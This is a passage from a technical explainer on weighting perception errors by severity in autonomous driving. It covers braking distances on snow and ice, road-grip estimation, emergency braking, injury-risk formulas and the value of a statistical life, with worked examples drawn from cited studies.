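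The gap in recall for person pixels was even wider on the pavements at the side of the image than in the road region. On the pavements, recall was 99.86 per cent with the altruistic table, 93.93 per cent with equal costs and 54.81 per cent with the egoistic table. The altruistic table found more people but also produced many more false alarms, and precision fell from 88.36 per cent with equal costs to 39.42 per cent. For buildings in the road region, the altruistic table lowered recall from 94.94 to 93.65 per cent and precision from 80.99 to 22.56 per cent.

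These figures are for pixels, not people. Chan and colleagues observed that the network mainly missed small parts of people who were partly hidden, for example behind a car. Missing 6 per cent of the pixels is therefore much less serious than missing 6 per cent of the people.

A designer can also apply the costs during training, as Ferzana (2026), in *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction*, did for a simulated wheeled robot. The software had to predict whether the robot would run into trouble in the next five seconds. Ferzana set the cost of straying from the path at 1, a near-miss at 5 and a collision at 25, and gave costlier events more weight in training. The main simulation produced no collisions, so near-misses were the most severe events in it. For logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, the results were:

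| Measure | Without severity weights | With severity weights |
|---|---|---|
| Near-misses predicted | 85.1% | 98.5% |
| False-alarm rate | 14.3% | 33.3% |
| Total cost of missed events | 1,940 | 313 |
| F1 | 0.853 | 0.804 |

F1 is a standard score that combines precision and recall without regard to severity. It fell even though the cost of missed events dropped to about a sixth, so a designer who selected models by F1 would have rejected the safer version.

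When Ferzana compared methods at the same false-alarm rate, though, the advantage almost disappeared, with 98.6 against 98.4 per cent of severe events detected. The weights had mostly made the classifier more likely to warn and had hardly improved its ability to tell dangerous situations from safe ones. A designer could probably get most of the benefit by keeping the original probabilities and lowering the threshold. The two flood-detection systems could likewise be a single classifier with two different thresholds.

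### Grading errors by severity

Other researchers keep the usual labels but grade the errors afterwards. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (Gao, Wen and Machida, 2025) tabulates every possible confusion between two traffic signs and gives each a severity level. Level 0 errors score 0 points and pose no safety risk, as when a car mistakes a pedestrian crossing sign for a school crossing sign. Level 1 errors score 1 point and have minor effects that are unlikely to cause an accident. Level 2 errors score 10 points and could cause a serious accident, as when a car reads a speed limit of 30 as 80.

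The study combined three neural networks in several ways and tested the combinations on 6,315 images of German traffic signs. In one combination, the language model GPT-4o proposed a weight for each network's vote. In another, the weights came from the networks' severity scores on separate images.

| Source of the weights | Accuracy | Level 2 errors | Level 1 errors | Severity points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
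| GPT-4o | 98.50% | 13 | 42 | 172 |
| Severity scores | 98.40% | 11 | 24 | 134 |

The first combination made about 95 errors and the second about 101, so the first is more accurate. But the second made fewer errors at both harmful levels, and would score fewer points even if a level 2 error counted for 5 or 100 points instead of 10. The difference at level 2 is only two images out of 6,315, which could easily be due to chance.

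Some of the grades are also debatable. Gao and colleagues give level 0 to a stop sign that the software misreads as a danger warning or as "go right", although a car that drives past a stop sign could hit someone at the junction. A reader can at least find that grade in the table and object to it, whereas an accuracy figure weights the same confusion implicitly, with no entry to check.

A fixed grade for each confusion doesn't reflect where the object is. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, point out that standard detection scores penalise missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane as heavily as missing a car 10 metres straight ahead. They instead estimate the effort each error would require of the car. For a missed object, the measure is the hardest braking the car would have needed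 to avoid it. For a false alarm, it is the total speed the car would have lost by braking for as long as the false detection lasted. A third measure covers the sideways acceleration needed to steer clear.

Kaul and colleagues applied these measures to three detection systems on two public collections of recorded drives, nuScenes and Argoverse 2. They rated a missed object as "safe" if the car would never have needed to brake harder than 2 metres per second squared, which is comfortable braking. Overall, 65 to 93 per cent of errors fell below their thresholds. For nuScenes, they report 70 to 84 per cent for missed objects and 76 to 93 per cent for false alarms. The 70 per cent looks slightly too high, because one system missed 687 trucks and 222 of those misses were critical or worse, so at most 68 per cent were safe.

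Kaul and colleagues' results for cars on nuScenes include a real case of more errors at a lower cost. CenterPoint produced 40,172 false detections and AB3DMOT produced 36,239. But AB3DMOT's lasted longer, and the unnecessary loss of speed totalled about 60,000 metres per second, against 40,000 for CenterPoint. The third system, BEVFusion, resembled System A in that it made by far the fewest errors but missed the most cars. Part of that difference may be because all three systems used the same confidence cut-off, which made some more cautious than others.

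Each system also missed several hundred objects in the highest category, "imminent", meaning the car would have needed emergency braking. Kaul and colleagues warn that these counts are upper bounds. Their filter only checks whether two vehicles could physically reach the same spot, without using lane information, so it includes oncoming traffic on the far side of the road. Roughly 90 per cent of the missed cars on nuScenes that they rated critical or worse were outside the test car's path. A stricter filter that follows one predicted path per vehicle reduced the number of missed objects on nuScenes rated critical or worse from 2,946 to 47. This filter can overlook collisions that would happen if a vehicle later changed course, so the true number is uncertain. Kaul and colleagues recommend their measures for finding errors worth a closer look, not for certifying that a car is safe.

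The "safe" rating also assumes good grip between tyre and road. Kaul and colleagues cap braking at 10 metres per second squared, which a car can reach only on a dry surface. A car that could avoid a missed object with comfortable braking on dry asphalt may be unable to brake hard enough on ice.

*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) likewise reports that raising a detector's standard scores does not necessarily raise its safety scores. It also reports that fine-tuning detectors for safety improved their standard accuracy, so designers don't always have to sacrifice one to improve the other.

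### The case for equal costs

Weighting all errors equally does have practical advantages. Anyone can calculate accuracy from a list of labels, and two laboratories can compare results without first agreeing on how bad each error is. If every laboratory set its own weights, some would be tempted to choose weights that flattered their system. Equal weighting also lets engineers avoid stating publicly how many needless stops they would accept to prevent one passenger from drowning.

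Chan and colleagues argue that using equal costs is still a value judgement. The usual decision rules already define a cost for every confusion, so someone has made the choice whether or not they noticed. They also describe a second rule that looks just as neutral, which picks the class for which the image is most typical, regardless of how common the class is. This amounts to giving an error more weight the rarer the true class is. On the 100,000 road segments, the second rule would treat missing a flood as 999 times as bad as a false alarm. If one segment in ten were flooded, the ratio would drop to 9, although driving into the water would be just as dangerous. Both rules seem natural mathematically, but the weight they give a missed flood differs by a factor of hundreds, so an engineer can't choose between them without taking a view on costs.

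The worry about comparability is more serious, but researchers can address it without assuming equal costs. If they publish how often each class was mistaken for each other class, readers can apply their own costs. For example, readers can work out from the four counts for each of Systems A and B that B is better whenever a flood is more than 27 times as bad as a stop. Flores and colleagues suggest averaging a classifier's performance over a plausible range of cost ratios, which requires agreement on the range but not on a single figure. The exact ratio may matter little. When Ferzana reduced the costs from 1, 5 and 25 to 1, 2 and 5, the software still predicted 96.0 per cent of near-misses, compared with 85.1 per cent without severity weights.

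Weighting all errors equally does little harm in some situations. Flores and colleagues consider accuracy meaningful when the two kinds of error are about equally bad, the hazard is as common in use as it was in testing, and the people affected agree on the trade-off, but they say these conditions rarely hold in practice. Comparing accuracy also identifies the better system if one makes fewer errors of every kind than the other, because that system does less harm however the errors are weighted. And if a car slows to the same speed for snow as for ice, confusing the two doesn't change its behaviour, so there is little reason to count that error.

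Error costs also matter less when a classifier is nearly always certain and right. In Ferzana's simulation, severity weights cut the cost of missed events by 1,627 for logistic regression, but by only 17, from 24 to 7, for XGBoost, a more powerful method. A car that gives almost every lane a flood probability close to 0 or 100 per cent will stop at nearly the same places whether its threshold is 0.2 per cent or 50 per cent. The threshold matters for lanes with probabilities between those two values, such as one with a dark, shining patch at dusk that the software puts at 2 per cent.

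## How a misread road surface leads to a crash, and why its cost changes with speed

The cost of mistaking snow for dry asphalt depends on the car's speed and on what lies ahead, so it isn't fixed like the costs in the earlier tables. The mistake does harm only if the car needs more road to stop than it has.

### Grip and braking distance

A car slows down by pushing against the road through its tyres. *Grip*, or the friction coefficient, is the hardest push the tyres can manage as a fraction of the car's weight. With a grip of 0.5, a car can slow down at half the acceleration of gravity, which is 9.81 metres per second squared. A car that brakes as hard as its grip allows stops within

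braking distance = v² / (2 × grip × 9.81)

where v is its speed in metres per second and the distance is in metres. The car's weight drops out, because a heavier car needs more force to stop but also presses harder on the road. Doubling the speed quadruples the distance, and halving the grip doubles it.

In *Dense Road Surface Grip Map Prediction from Multimodal Image Data*, Maanpää, Pesonen and colleagues (2024) measured grip on Finnish roads with a sensor-equipped research car. Their readings clustered around 0.82 on dry roads and 0.35 on snowy ones, and fell to 0.1 on ice or very deep water. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), a car therefore needs about 25 metres to stop on a dry road, 58 on snow and 204 on ice.

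Suppose a car's software mistakes a snowy road for a dry one, and an obstacle comes into view 30 metres ahead. At 20 m/s, the car could have stopped on a dry road with 5 metres to spare. On snow, it brakes as hard as it can and still hits the obstacle at 13.9 m/s, or about 50 km/h. That speed is the square root of 400 − 206, where 400 is the square of the original speed and 206 is twice the product of the friction coefficient (0.35), gravitational acceleration (9.81 m/s²) and the distance (30 m). At 10 m/s, the car stops on the snow after 15 metres, so the same misidentification doesn't cause a crash.

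| Speed | Braking distance, dry | Braking distance, snow | Impact speed on snow, obstacle 30 m ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 6 m | 15 m | Stops in time |
| 14 m/s (50 km/h) | 12 m | 29 m | Stops in time |
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 14 m | 33 m | 16 km/h |
| 17 m/s (61 km/h) | 18 m | 42 m | 33 km/h |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 25 m | 58 m | 50 km/h |

The harm begins abruptly at about 52 km/h. A braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres, so a car that needs just 3 more metres to stop hits the obstacle at 16 km/h. The safe speed also depends on which surface the software has missed. On ice, even the car travelling at 36 km/h would hit the obstacle at 23 km/h.

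The opposite mistake, taking a dry road for a snowy one, mostly makes the trip slower. The car might keep to 52 km/h when it could have stopped within 30 metres even at 79 km/h, and so lose about 24 seconds per kilometre.

### How speed and surroundings change the threshold

The probability of snow at which the car should slow down depends on its speed, because missing snow does more harm at higher speeds. A rough measure of harm is the square of the impact speed in metres per second, which is proportional to the energy of the crash. This measure does not settle how heavily to weigh an injury at a given speed. Suppose slowing to 50 km/h counts as 10 on this scale, whatever the surface. At 20 m/s, failing to slow on snow counts as 194, so the car should slow if the chance of snow is above 10/194, or about 5 per cent. The threshold rises to 12 per cent at 17 m/s and 53 per cent at 15 m/s. At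 14 m/s or less, the car has no reason to slow for an obstacle at this distance, even if snow is certain.

A single threshold for all speeds would therefore be wrong in some of these cases. A threshold of 5 per cent would cause many needless delays at 15 m/s, while one of 53 per cent would be dangerously high at 20 m/s.

These figures assume that an obstacle appears 30 metres ahead. On an empty, straight road, the car could misread the surface for kilometres without harm. If an obstacle appeared only one time in a hundred, the expected cost of missing the snow would fall to a hundredth of these values. A car's surroundings therefore matter as much as its speed, and the two can interact.

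*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) found such an interaction in a mathematical model of an automated car that had the same probability of a perception failure, such as 1 in 1,000, in different driving situations. At high speed, failures harmed safety more in free driving than at intersections, but the reverse was true at low speed. The paper suggests that a developer should improve perception for fast, free driving first and for slow, free driving last. That ranking comes from a single model and may not suit every road network, but a developer couldn't have worked it out from the overall failure rate alone.

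### Two ways a wrong belief causes the crash

In the 30-metre example, the car brakes fully as soon as it sees the obstacle, regardless of what it believes about the surface. The misidentification mattered earlier, when it led the car to choose a speed that was safe only on a dry road.

A wrong belief can also make a car brake too late. Suppose a car waits until the obstacle is exactly as far away as the distance it thinks it needs to stop. If the true grip is lower than the assumed grip, it reaches the obstacle at

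v × √(1 − true grip / assumed grip)

If the software mistakes snow for dry asphalt and starts braking only at the distance it would need on dry asphalt, the car hits the obstacle at 76 per cent of its original speed, however fast it was going. The car travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h), which stopped easily when it braked at 30 metres, would hit the obstacle at 27 km/h. A low speed protects the car from a misread surface only if the car doesn't use up the spare distance by braking later.

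The braking formula leaves out reaction time, and a car at 20 m/s travels 20 metres for each second of it. In *RoadSaW*, Cordes, Reinders and colleagues cite stopping distances from 50 km/h of 21 metres on dry asphalt and 33 metres on wet cobblestones. From that speed, the formula gives 12 metres for a grip of 0.82, and about 0.7 seconds of reaction time would account for the remaining 9 metres on dry asphalt.

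*Real-Time GPU-Accelerated Monte Carlo Evaluation of Safety-Critical AEB Systems Under Uncertainty* (2026) lists further limits of a similar straight-line model. The model uses a single grip value, although real grip varies with how much the tyre slips, and it doesn't cover curves or swerves. It also ignores brake fade, the loss of braking power as brakes heat up, so it may underestimate stopping distances under repeated heavy braking. The distances above are therefore closer to a best case than to real performance.

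### Emergency braking that assumes full grip

Automatic emergency braking, which many ordinary cars have, tends to brake late. In *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations*, Zimmermann, Mönnich and colleagues (2025), who work for Bosch, simulated 925 real crashes from Germany in which the front of a car had hit the side of another car or a bicycle. They replayed each crash with the system added to the striking car.

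The simulated system waited until the last moment when full braking could still prevent the crash, which reduces false alarms. It calculated that moment from an assumed deceleration of 9 metres per second squared, which requires a grip of about 0.92. In the crash records, grip averaged 0.81 and was as low as 0.18. By the formula for late braking, even a car with average grip would still be moving at about a third of its original speed when it reached the other vehicle.

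With one radar and one camera, the system prevented 36.4 per cent of the crashes. Missing information about low grip was the most common cause of failure, at 27.7 per cent of all cases. When Zimmermann and colleagues gave the system the true grip and removed a rule that delayed braking while the driver could still steer clear, it prevented 62.3 per cent. That rule had caused the failure in 14.5 per cent of cases, so the grip information explains only part of the improvement.

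Knowing the grip also didn't prevent every crash on a slippery road. A car with less grip has to brake earlier, and in 5.7 per cent of cases it needed to start braking more than 1.25 seconds before the crash, when the system was not yet allowed to brake. In another 1.6 per cent, something still hid the other vehicle when braking should have begun.

*Binary Road Surface Classification Using Machine Learning on Production Vehicle Signals* states that emergency braking assumes dry-road grip to avoid false alarms, and the braking formula shows why. A car approaching a stationary vehicle at 20 m/s would start braking 25 metres away, about 1.2 seconds before impact, if it assumed a dry road. If it assumed snow, it would start 58 metres away, 2.9 seconds before impact. On a dry road, the driver might well brake or steer during those extra 1.7 seconds, so a system that always assumed snow would often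 brake hard unnecessarily. A system that knew the grip could brake early on snow and later on dry asphalt.

Gentler braking makes the surface matter less. Zimmermann and colleagues also tested a partial brake that slowed the car at only 4 metres per second squared, for which a grip of 0.41 is enough. It prevented 74.4 per cent of crashes when it could start up to 2 seconds before the crash, and 41.0 per cent when it was limited to the last 1.25 seconds. With the 2-second limit, failures caused by unknown low grip made up only 0.6 per cent of all cases. However, this brake also had the advantage of receiving the other vehicle's position by radio, which let it detect the vehicle around corners.

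### Seeing the surface in advance

A car that chooses its speed to suit the surface has to recognise that surface before reaching it. Waymo writes in *creating an all weather driver* (2025) that its software can tell snow, slush, ice and normal road apart, and that the car adjusts its speed, acceleration and braking when it detects lower traction.

Cordes and colleagues trained a network to recognise asphalt, concrete and cobblestones, wet or dry, in camera images from a test track. Its F1 score was 92 per cent for patches of road 7.5 metres ahead, but 80 per cent for patches 30 metres ahead. A car at 20 m/s covers 7.5 metres in less than 0.4 seconds, so the network was most accurate where the car had almost no time to respond.

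Their results also depended heavily on the camera's position and the conditions. A second network scored 96 per cent on images from a truck, but only 29 and 51 per cent on two sets from a car. The car's camera was lower, and raindrops and windscreen wipers sometimes obscured its view.

Researchers also need to know the true state of the road, and people don't always agree about it. *RoadFormer* reports that its network tended to confuse wet roads with standing water, and suggests that subjective labelling may be part of the reason.

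Maanpää and colleagues instead labelled their data with an optical sensor on the car, which estimated the thickness of water, ice and snow on the road and, from these, the grip. They recorded 37 hours of driving over 1,538 kilometres, mostly around Helsinki in autumn and winter, with some in Lapland in spring. They then matched each sensor reading to earlier images of the same spot, taken from up to 50 metres away, and used these pairs to train a neural network to predict the grip on the road ahead.

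On test images, the network's typical error was about 0.06. Maanpää and colleagues estimate that the sensor's readings are accurate to about 0.1 at best, so the network could match the sensor closely and still be wrong about the road. In one case, the network failed to detect the low grip in an area under deep water, which is the kind of mistake that matters in the flooded-lane example.

Measuring accuracy by the typical error also treats all errors of the same size as equally serious. At 20 m/s, a car that overestimates the grip by 0.1 underestimates its braking distance by about 3 metres if the true grip is 0.72, but by 23 metres if it is 0.25. An error on a slippery road can therefore be several times as serious as an equal error on a road with good grip.

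### From class probabilities to a safe speed

A car can also predict how likely each surface is and work out the grip from that. Maanpää, Pesonen and colleagues (2025), in *Road Grip Uncertainty Estimation Through Surface State Segmentation*, tried this with the same driving data, using only the camera images. Their network gives every pixel of road a probability for each of five classes: dry, wet, snowy, icy and slushy. Each class has its own grip distribution, which shows how often each grip value occurred on that surface in the training data. The method then mixes the five distributions in proportion to the class probabilities:

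probability of grip g = Σ P(c) × Q(g, c), summed over all classes c

Here P(c) is the probability that the surface belongs to class c, and Q(g, c) is the probability of grip g on a surface of that class. The car can calculate the *5th-percentile grip* from the mixture, which is the value the true grip should exceed 95 per cent of the time.

A simplified example shows what this adds. Suppose the software gives a stretch of road a 94 per cent chance of being dry, 5 per cent of being snowy and 1 per cent of being icy, with a single grip value for each surface (0.82, 0.35 and 0.1). The mean grip is

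0.94 × 0.82 + 0.05 × 0.35 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.79

To find the 5th percentile, start from the lowest grip and add up the probabilities. Ice accounts for 1 per cent, and adding snow brings the total to 6 per cent, so the 5th-percentile grip is 0.35. If the car wants to be able to stop within 30 metres, the mean grip allows a speed of 78 km/h and the 5th-percentile grip allows 52 km/h. If an obstacle then appears 30 metres ahead, the outcomes are:

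| Speed | Dry (94%) | Snow (5%) | Ice (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78 km/h | Stops after 29 m | Hits at 58 km/h | Hits at 73 km/h |
| 52 km/h | Stops after 13 m | Stops after 30 m | Hits at 44 km/h |

The mean grip, 0.79, is a poor guide because none of the three surfaces has that grip. It is close to the value for a dry road, so a car that relies on it behaves almost as though snow and ice were impossible.

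The 5th percentile has its own weakness, since it does not reflect how low the grip is in the worst 5 per cent of cases. If the road had a 96 per cent chance of being dry and a 4 per cent chance of being icy, the 5th-percentile grip would be 0.82. The car could then travel at 79 km/h, but on ice it would hit the obstacle at 74 km/h. A small change in the probabilities can also raise the permitted speed sharply, from 52 to 79 km/h if the combined chance of snow and ice falls from 6 to 4 per cent. Comparing the expected costs of different speeds avoids both problems, but it requires assigning a cost to each collision.

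### How the grip estimates performed

Maanpää and colleagues' network identified the correct surface class 94.9 per cent of the time on the test images. To assess its grip estimates, they compared the method with four others that predict grip and its uncertainty directly from the image. They also tested all five on three drives recorded on different days and roads from the training data. The table below shows how often the measured grip was above the predicted 5th percentile, which should happen 95 per cent of the time.

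| Data | Conditions | Method based on surface classes | Four direct methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test set | Varied | 97.3% | 89.5–96.7% |
| Drive 1 | Snowfall, dark | 88.8% | 80.1–97.0% |
| Drive 2 | Snowy, daylight | 99.6% | 86.6–93.6% |
| Drive 3 | Wet and slushy | 97.7% | 67.5–82.7% |

The class-based method was the most consistent. On the wet and slushy drive, one of the direct methods set its lower limit for grip too high for about a third of the measurements, while the class-based method did so for only 2.3 per cent. A plausible reason is that its grip distribution for each class is fixed, so unfamiliar images can change only the mixture of classes.

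The class-based method did worse on the dark, snowy drive, where the true grip was below the limit about one time in nine instead of one in twenty. For one of the direct methods, the true grip was at or above the limit 97.0 per cent of the time on that drive. When Maanpää and colleagues replaced the network's classes with the sensor's, the class-based method improved from 88.8 to 93.3 per cent, so misidentified surfaces caused much of the shortfall.

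Counting how often the true grip fell below the limit leaves out how far below it fell. On the wet and slushy drive, the class-based method rarely set the limit too high, but in a tenth of those cases the true grip was more than 0.16 below the limit. That was a larger gap than any direct method had on the three drives.

The method's caution can also slow a car more than necessary. On the main test set, its average 5th-percentile grip was 0.58. Among the direct methods that set the limit too high there, the one closest to the 95 per cent target averaged 0.64. At those grip levels, a car could stop within 30 metres from about 66 and 70 km/h respectively. Maanpää and colleagues found that some of the method's estimates were needlessly uncertain, and they suggest combining the two approaches.

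They consider errors of around 0.1 small enough for automated driving, since many other things affect the grip between tyre and road. This seems optimistic for slippery roads, because such an error can add 23 metres to the stopping distance on snow at 20 m/s.

### Judging grip from the car's own movements

A car can also infer grip from how its wheels behave, rather than by looking ahead. In *Binary Road Surface Classification Using Machine Learning on Production Vehicle Signals*, engineers from Goodyear and the University of Illinois used signals that ordinary cars already record, such as wheel speeds, wheel torques and acceleration. They collected about 20 hours of driving on dry or damp roads and 10 hours on snow or ice, in an electric car with winter tyres. They divided the recordings into windows of a few seconds, and two models, a set of decision trees and a neural network, labelled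 each window as "grip" or "slip".

| Model | Slippery windows recognised | Grippy windows recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | 92% | 98% |
| Neural network | 89% | 99% |

Both models made the dangerous mistake, missing a slippery surface, at a higher rate than they raised false alarms. The decision trees missed 8 per cent of slippery windows and raised false alarms in 2 per cent of grippy ones, while the neural network's figures were 11 and 1 per cent. On a road where only one window in twenty was slippery, the decision trees would still give nearly five false alarms for every miss. But a miss at high speed can do far more harm than five false alarms, so a designer would probably want to lower the threshold for reporting "slip".

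The models' real performance may also be worse than these figures. Each window started a tenth of a second after the one before, and the engineers assigned individual windows to either training or testing. A 4-second test window could therefore share 97.5 per cent of its data with a training window, so the models may partly have been recognising stretches of road they had already seen. The engineers also inspected results from separate, longer drives, but did not measure error rates on them.

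They also left out wet roads, because slipperiness depends on the depth of the water, which they couldn't measure. Slush and changes from one surface to another were missing too, which made the task much easier than the one a car faces in winter. A quick answer matters most when a car leaves dry asphalt for a patch of ice.

The system would detect such a change around 3 seconds late, because the engineers smoothed its output over 30 successive results to keep it stable. At 20 m/s the car would travel 60 metres in that time, slightly more than its braking distance on snow. Signals from the wheels may still help a car choose its speed on a long snowy road, but they come too late to help on a short icy patch.

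### Adjusting costs to the situation

If the cost of a misidentification depends on speed and surroundings, a designer can build that into the costs themselves. Ferzana, whose simulated robot appeared in the previous section, did this by multiplying the fixed cost of each event by

1 + 0.5 × speed + 1.5 × proximity + 1.0 × sensing uncertainty

Each of the three quantities runs from 0 to 1, and proximity is highest when the robot is closest to an obstacle. A near-miss, which had a fixed cost of 5 before these adjustments, could therefore cost up to 20 if the robot was moving at full speed beside an obstacle and its sensors were unreliable. Ferzana also gave costly events more influence on training when the robot was near an obstacle or its sensors were uncertain.

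Switching from fixed to adaptive costs reduced the total cost of missed events from 313 to 82, but raised the false-alarm rate from 33 to 50 per cent. At equal false-alarm rates, the total was 318 with fixed costs and 306 with adaptive costs, so almost all of the improvement came from warning more often.

The adaptive version raised the share of severe events the classifier predicted from 93.3 to 99.8 per cent when the robot was moving fast, but only from 99.3 to 99.6 per cent at low speed. That is the pattern one would hope for, but the two versions had different false-alarm rates. The share also rose sharply when the robot was far from obstacles, from 76.8 to 97.3 per cent, although the formula gives extra weight to events close to them. With fixed costs, the classifier already caught nearly everything at close range, which left little room for improvement.

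The original simulation had no collisions, so Ferzana ran another in which 108 of 600 trips ended in a collision. The adaptive version predicted 98.4 per cent of the windows that preceded a collision, compared with 96.6 per cent for the fixed-cost version. However, it gave false alarms in 80 per cent of safe windows, compared with 41 per cent for the fixed-cost version. Ferzana considers the fixed-cost version more practical for most uses.

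In the formula, speed alone can raise the cost of an event by at most half of its fixed value, and it can never turn a cost of zero into a large one. This limit matters for cars because, in the braking example, going from 14 to 20 m/s turns a harmless misidentification into a 50 km/h collision. A car that can estimate grip could instead calculate the impact speed for each possible surface at its current speed and distance, and enter the resulting harm in the cost table.

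## Putting a cost on injury and death

An impact speed is not yet a cost. If a car would hit a pedestrian at 50 km/h after misreading a snowy road as dry, its designer still has to estimate how serious the injuries would be and compare them with the delay of driving more slowly. The calculation has three steps:

cost of a miss = P(collision) × Σ P(level) × V(level), summed over all injury levels

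P(collision) is the chance that missing the hazard leads to a collision, P(level) is the chance of each level of injury in that collision, and V(level) is the value of preventing an injury of that level. Crash records can give at least rough estimates of the first two. The third is a value judgement, and keeping it separate lets people who disagree about it still agree on how often a 50 km/h impact kills.

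### From impact speed to injury

Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, propose a score for how dangerous a perception system's errors are. For pedestrians, they use two formulas that other researchers fitted to records of real accidents. The first is

chance of death = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = −8.0941 + 0.0012 × speed² + 0.0525 × age

The second has the same form, with z = −2.9893 + 0.0013 × speed² + 0.0286 × age, and gives the chance of a serious injury. Its symbol, KSI, usually stands for "killed or seriously injured", so the figures below treat it as including deaths. The paper gives no unit for speed, but km/h produces plausible results:

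| Impact speed | Death, aged 40 | Death or serious injury, aged 40 | Death, aged 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 km/h | 0.3% | 18% | 2.7% |
| 33 km/h | 0.9% | 39% | 7.0% |
| 50 km/h | 4.8% | 80% | 29% |
| 70 km/h | 47% | 99% | 88% |

The first three speeds are the impact speeds from the misread snowy road in the previous section. For a 40-year-old, the chance of death is about ten times as high at 70 km/h as at 50 km/h, so braking can save a life even when it doesn't prevent the collision.

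For collisions between vehicles, Gamerdinger and colleagues use a model fitted to US accidents. The model takes the relative speed and direction of impact and estimates the probabilities of at least a moderate injury (such as a simple fracture), at least a serious injury, and death. The two injury levels come from the MAIS scale, which grades casualties by their worst injury.

EPSM then converts these chances into a severity between 0 and 1. A pedestrian collision scores 0.8 or more if death is at least 50 per cent likely. Otherwise, it scores between 0.4 and 0.8 if a serious injury is at least 50 per cent likely. Scoring by the most likely outcome loses information needed to make a decision. When the speed rises from 50 to 70 km/h, the 40-year-old becomes ten times as likely to die, but the severity rises by less than a quarter, from 0.64 to 0.79. An expected cost would rise much more steeply.

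EPSM's version of the first step is also rough, because it multiplies severity by a "criticality" rather than by the probability of a collision. Criticality depends mainly on how soon two road users would collide or how closely they would pass. It is almost 1 if a collision is one second away and almost 0 at four seconds. A pedestrian walking at normal speed within about 5 or 6 metres of the car always gets 1, even when walking away from it, though that may be a sensible level of caution.

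Gamerdinger and colleagues tested the safety score on 4,995 frames from 159 simulated accidents, using simulated sensors. The average F1 for detecting objects was 0.974, while the average safety score for the same detections was 0.70 and the lowest was 0.02. In one scene, the car approached an intersection without detecting a vehicle coming from the left. The safety score fell from 0.74 to 0.04 as the two vehicles got closer, but F1 stayed between 0.76 and 0.93.

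The score helps engineers find dangerous errors after a test, when they know where everything really was. To choose an action, a car needs the injury probabilities themselves and a value for each injury.

### The value of a statistical life

Governments need such values too, for example when they decide whether a crash barrier is worth building. Many use the *value of a statistical life*, which measures how much people would pay for a small reduction in their own risk of dying. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to lower that risk by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average, and that total is the value of a statistical life.

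The U.S. Department of Transportation uses this figure for analyses with a base year of 2025. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and the department has since raised it to reflect changes in prices and real incomes. Researchers estimate such values from choices in which people trade money against danger. The department's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) gives job choices and consumer purchases as examples of decisions in which people consider injury and death.

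The department also sets comparable values for injuries, as fixed fractions of the value for a death. With a round figure of $13 million for a death, the values are:

| Worst injury | Fraction of a death | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.3% | $39,000 |
| Moderate | 4.7% | $611,000 |
| Serious | 10.5% | $1,365,000 |
| Severe | 26.6% | $3,458,000 |
| Critical | 59.3% | $7,709,000 |

The figure applies only to small risks, so it isn't refuted by the objection that no amount of money would persuade most people to die. But small risks add up across a fleet. If 100,000 passengers each face a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, at least one of them will probably die, and the victim's family is unlikely to think of the death as statistical.

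Another objection is that willingness to pay depends on ability to pay. The department uses the same figure for everyone, so a poor American's life counts for as much as a rich one's. However, a company that used each country's own figure would make its cars drive less cautiously in poorer countries.

The evidence from wages is also flawed, because workers may not know how dangerous a job is or may have no better offer. Those who accept the danger at least receive extra pay, whereas a pedestrian endangered by a taxi gains nothing when it saves its passengers a minute.

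These are good reasons not to treat the figure as the price of a person, but weaker reasons not to use it to choose a threshold, because the exact figure often has little effect on what the car should do.

### Thresholds in dollars

Suppose any stop, needed or not, costs $130 and a death costs $13 million. If driving on past the hazard always kills someone, the car should stop when the probability of the hazard is above 130/13,000,000, or 1 in 100,000. If doing so kills someone only once in 100 times, its expected cost is $130,000, and the threshold rises to 1 in 1,000.

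Using the current figure of $14.2 million would lower the first threshold from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 109,000. The chance that a miss kills has a much larger effect, and a designer may know it only to within a factor of ten, so better crash data would often improve the decision more than a better estimate of the value of a life.

We can use the same arithmetic to check the flooded-lane table, in which driving into the water costs 500 times as much as stopping. If stopping costs $130, driving into the water costs $65,000. That equals the cost of one death for every 200 cars that drive in, not counting injuries or wrecked cars.

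The $130 is also an assumption. It has to cover the passengers' time, which transport departments also price. The US department's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* notes that safety rules sometimes slow travel. The $130 also has to cover the danger of stopping. If one stop in a million causes a fatal rear-end collision, that risk alone costs $13 per stop. At one in 100,000, it would cost $130, without counting the delay.

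Non-fatal injuries can make up most of the cost of a miss. In the snowy-road example, suppose a 40-year-old pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead one time in a hundred, and slowing down enough to avoid a collision costs $130. The injury formulas and the department's fractions then give:

| Speed of the car | Impact speed | Cost of deaths per collision | Cost of serious injuries per collision | Slow down if the chance of snow exceeds |
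|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 km/h | 16 km/h | $44,000 | $242,000 | 4.5% |
| 61 km/h | 33 km/h | $119,000 | $526,000 | 2.0% |
| 72 km/h | 50 km/h | $620,000 | $1,031,000 | 0.8% |

A designer who counted only deaths would set the threshold for 72 km/h at 2.1 per cent instead of 0.8 per cent. These figures assume that "serious" means the same thing in the crash records and in the department's table, which may not be true. They also leave out minor and moderate injuries, so the true thresholds would be somewhat lower.

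### Risk classes instead of prices

Car engineers can avoid pricing injuries by sorting risks into classes, as the international safety standard ISO 26262 does. They list what could happen if an electrical or electronic system malfunctioned, and give each dangerous event three grades:

- Severity runs from S0, for no injuries, to S3, for injuries that are fatal or that the victim may well not survive.
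- Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and reflects how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous.
- Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and reflects how hard it would be for the driver or other people to avoid the harm.

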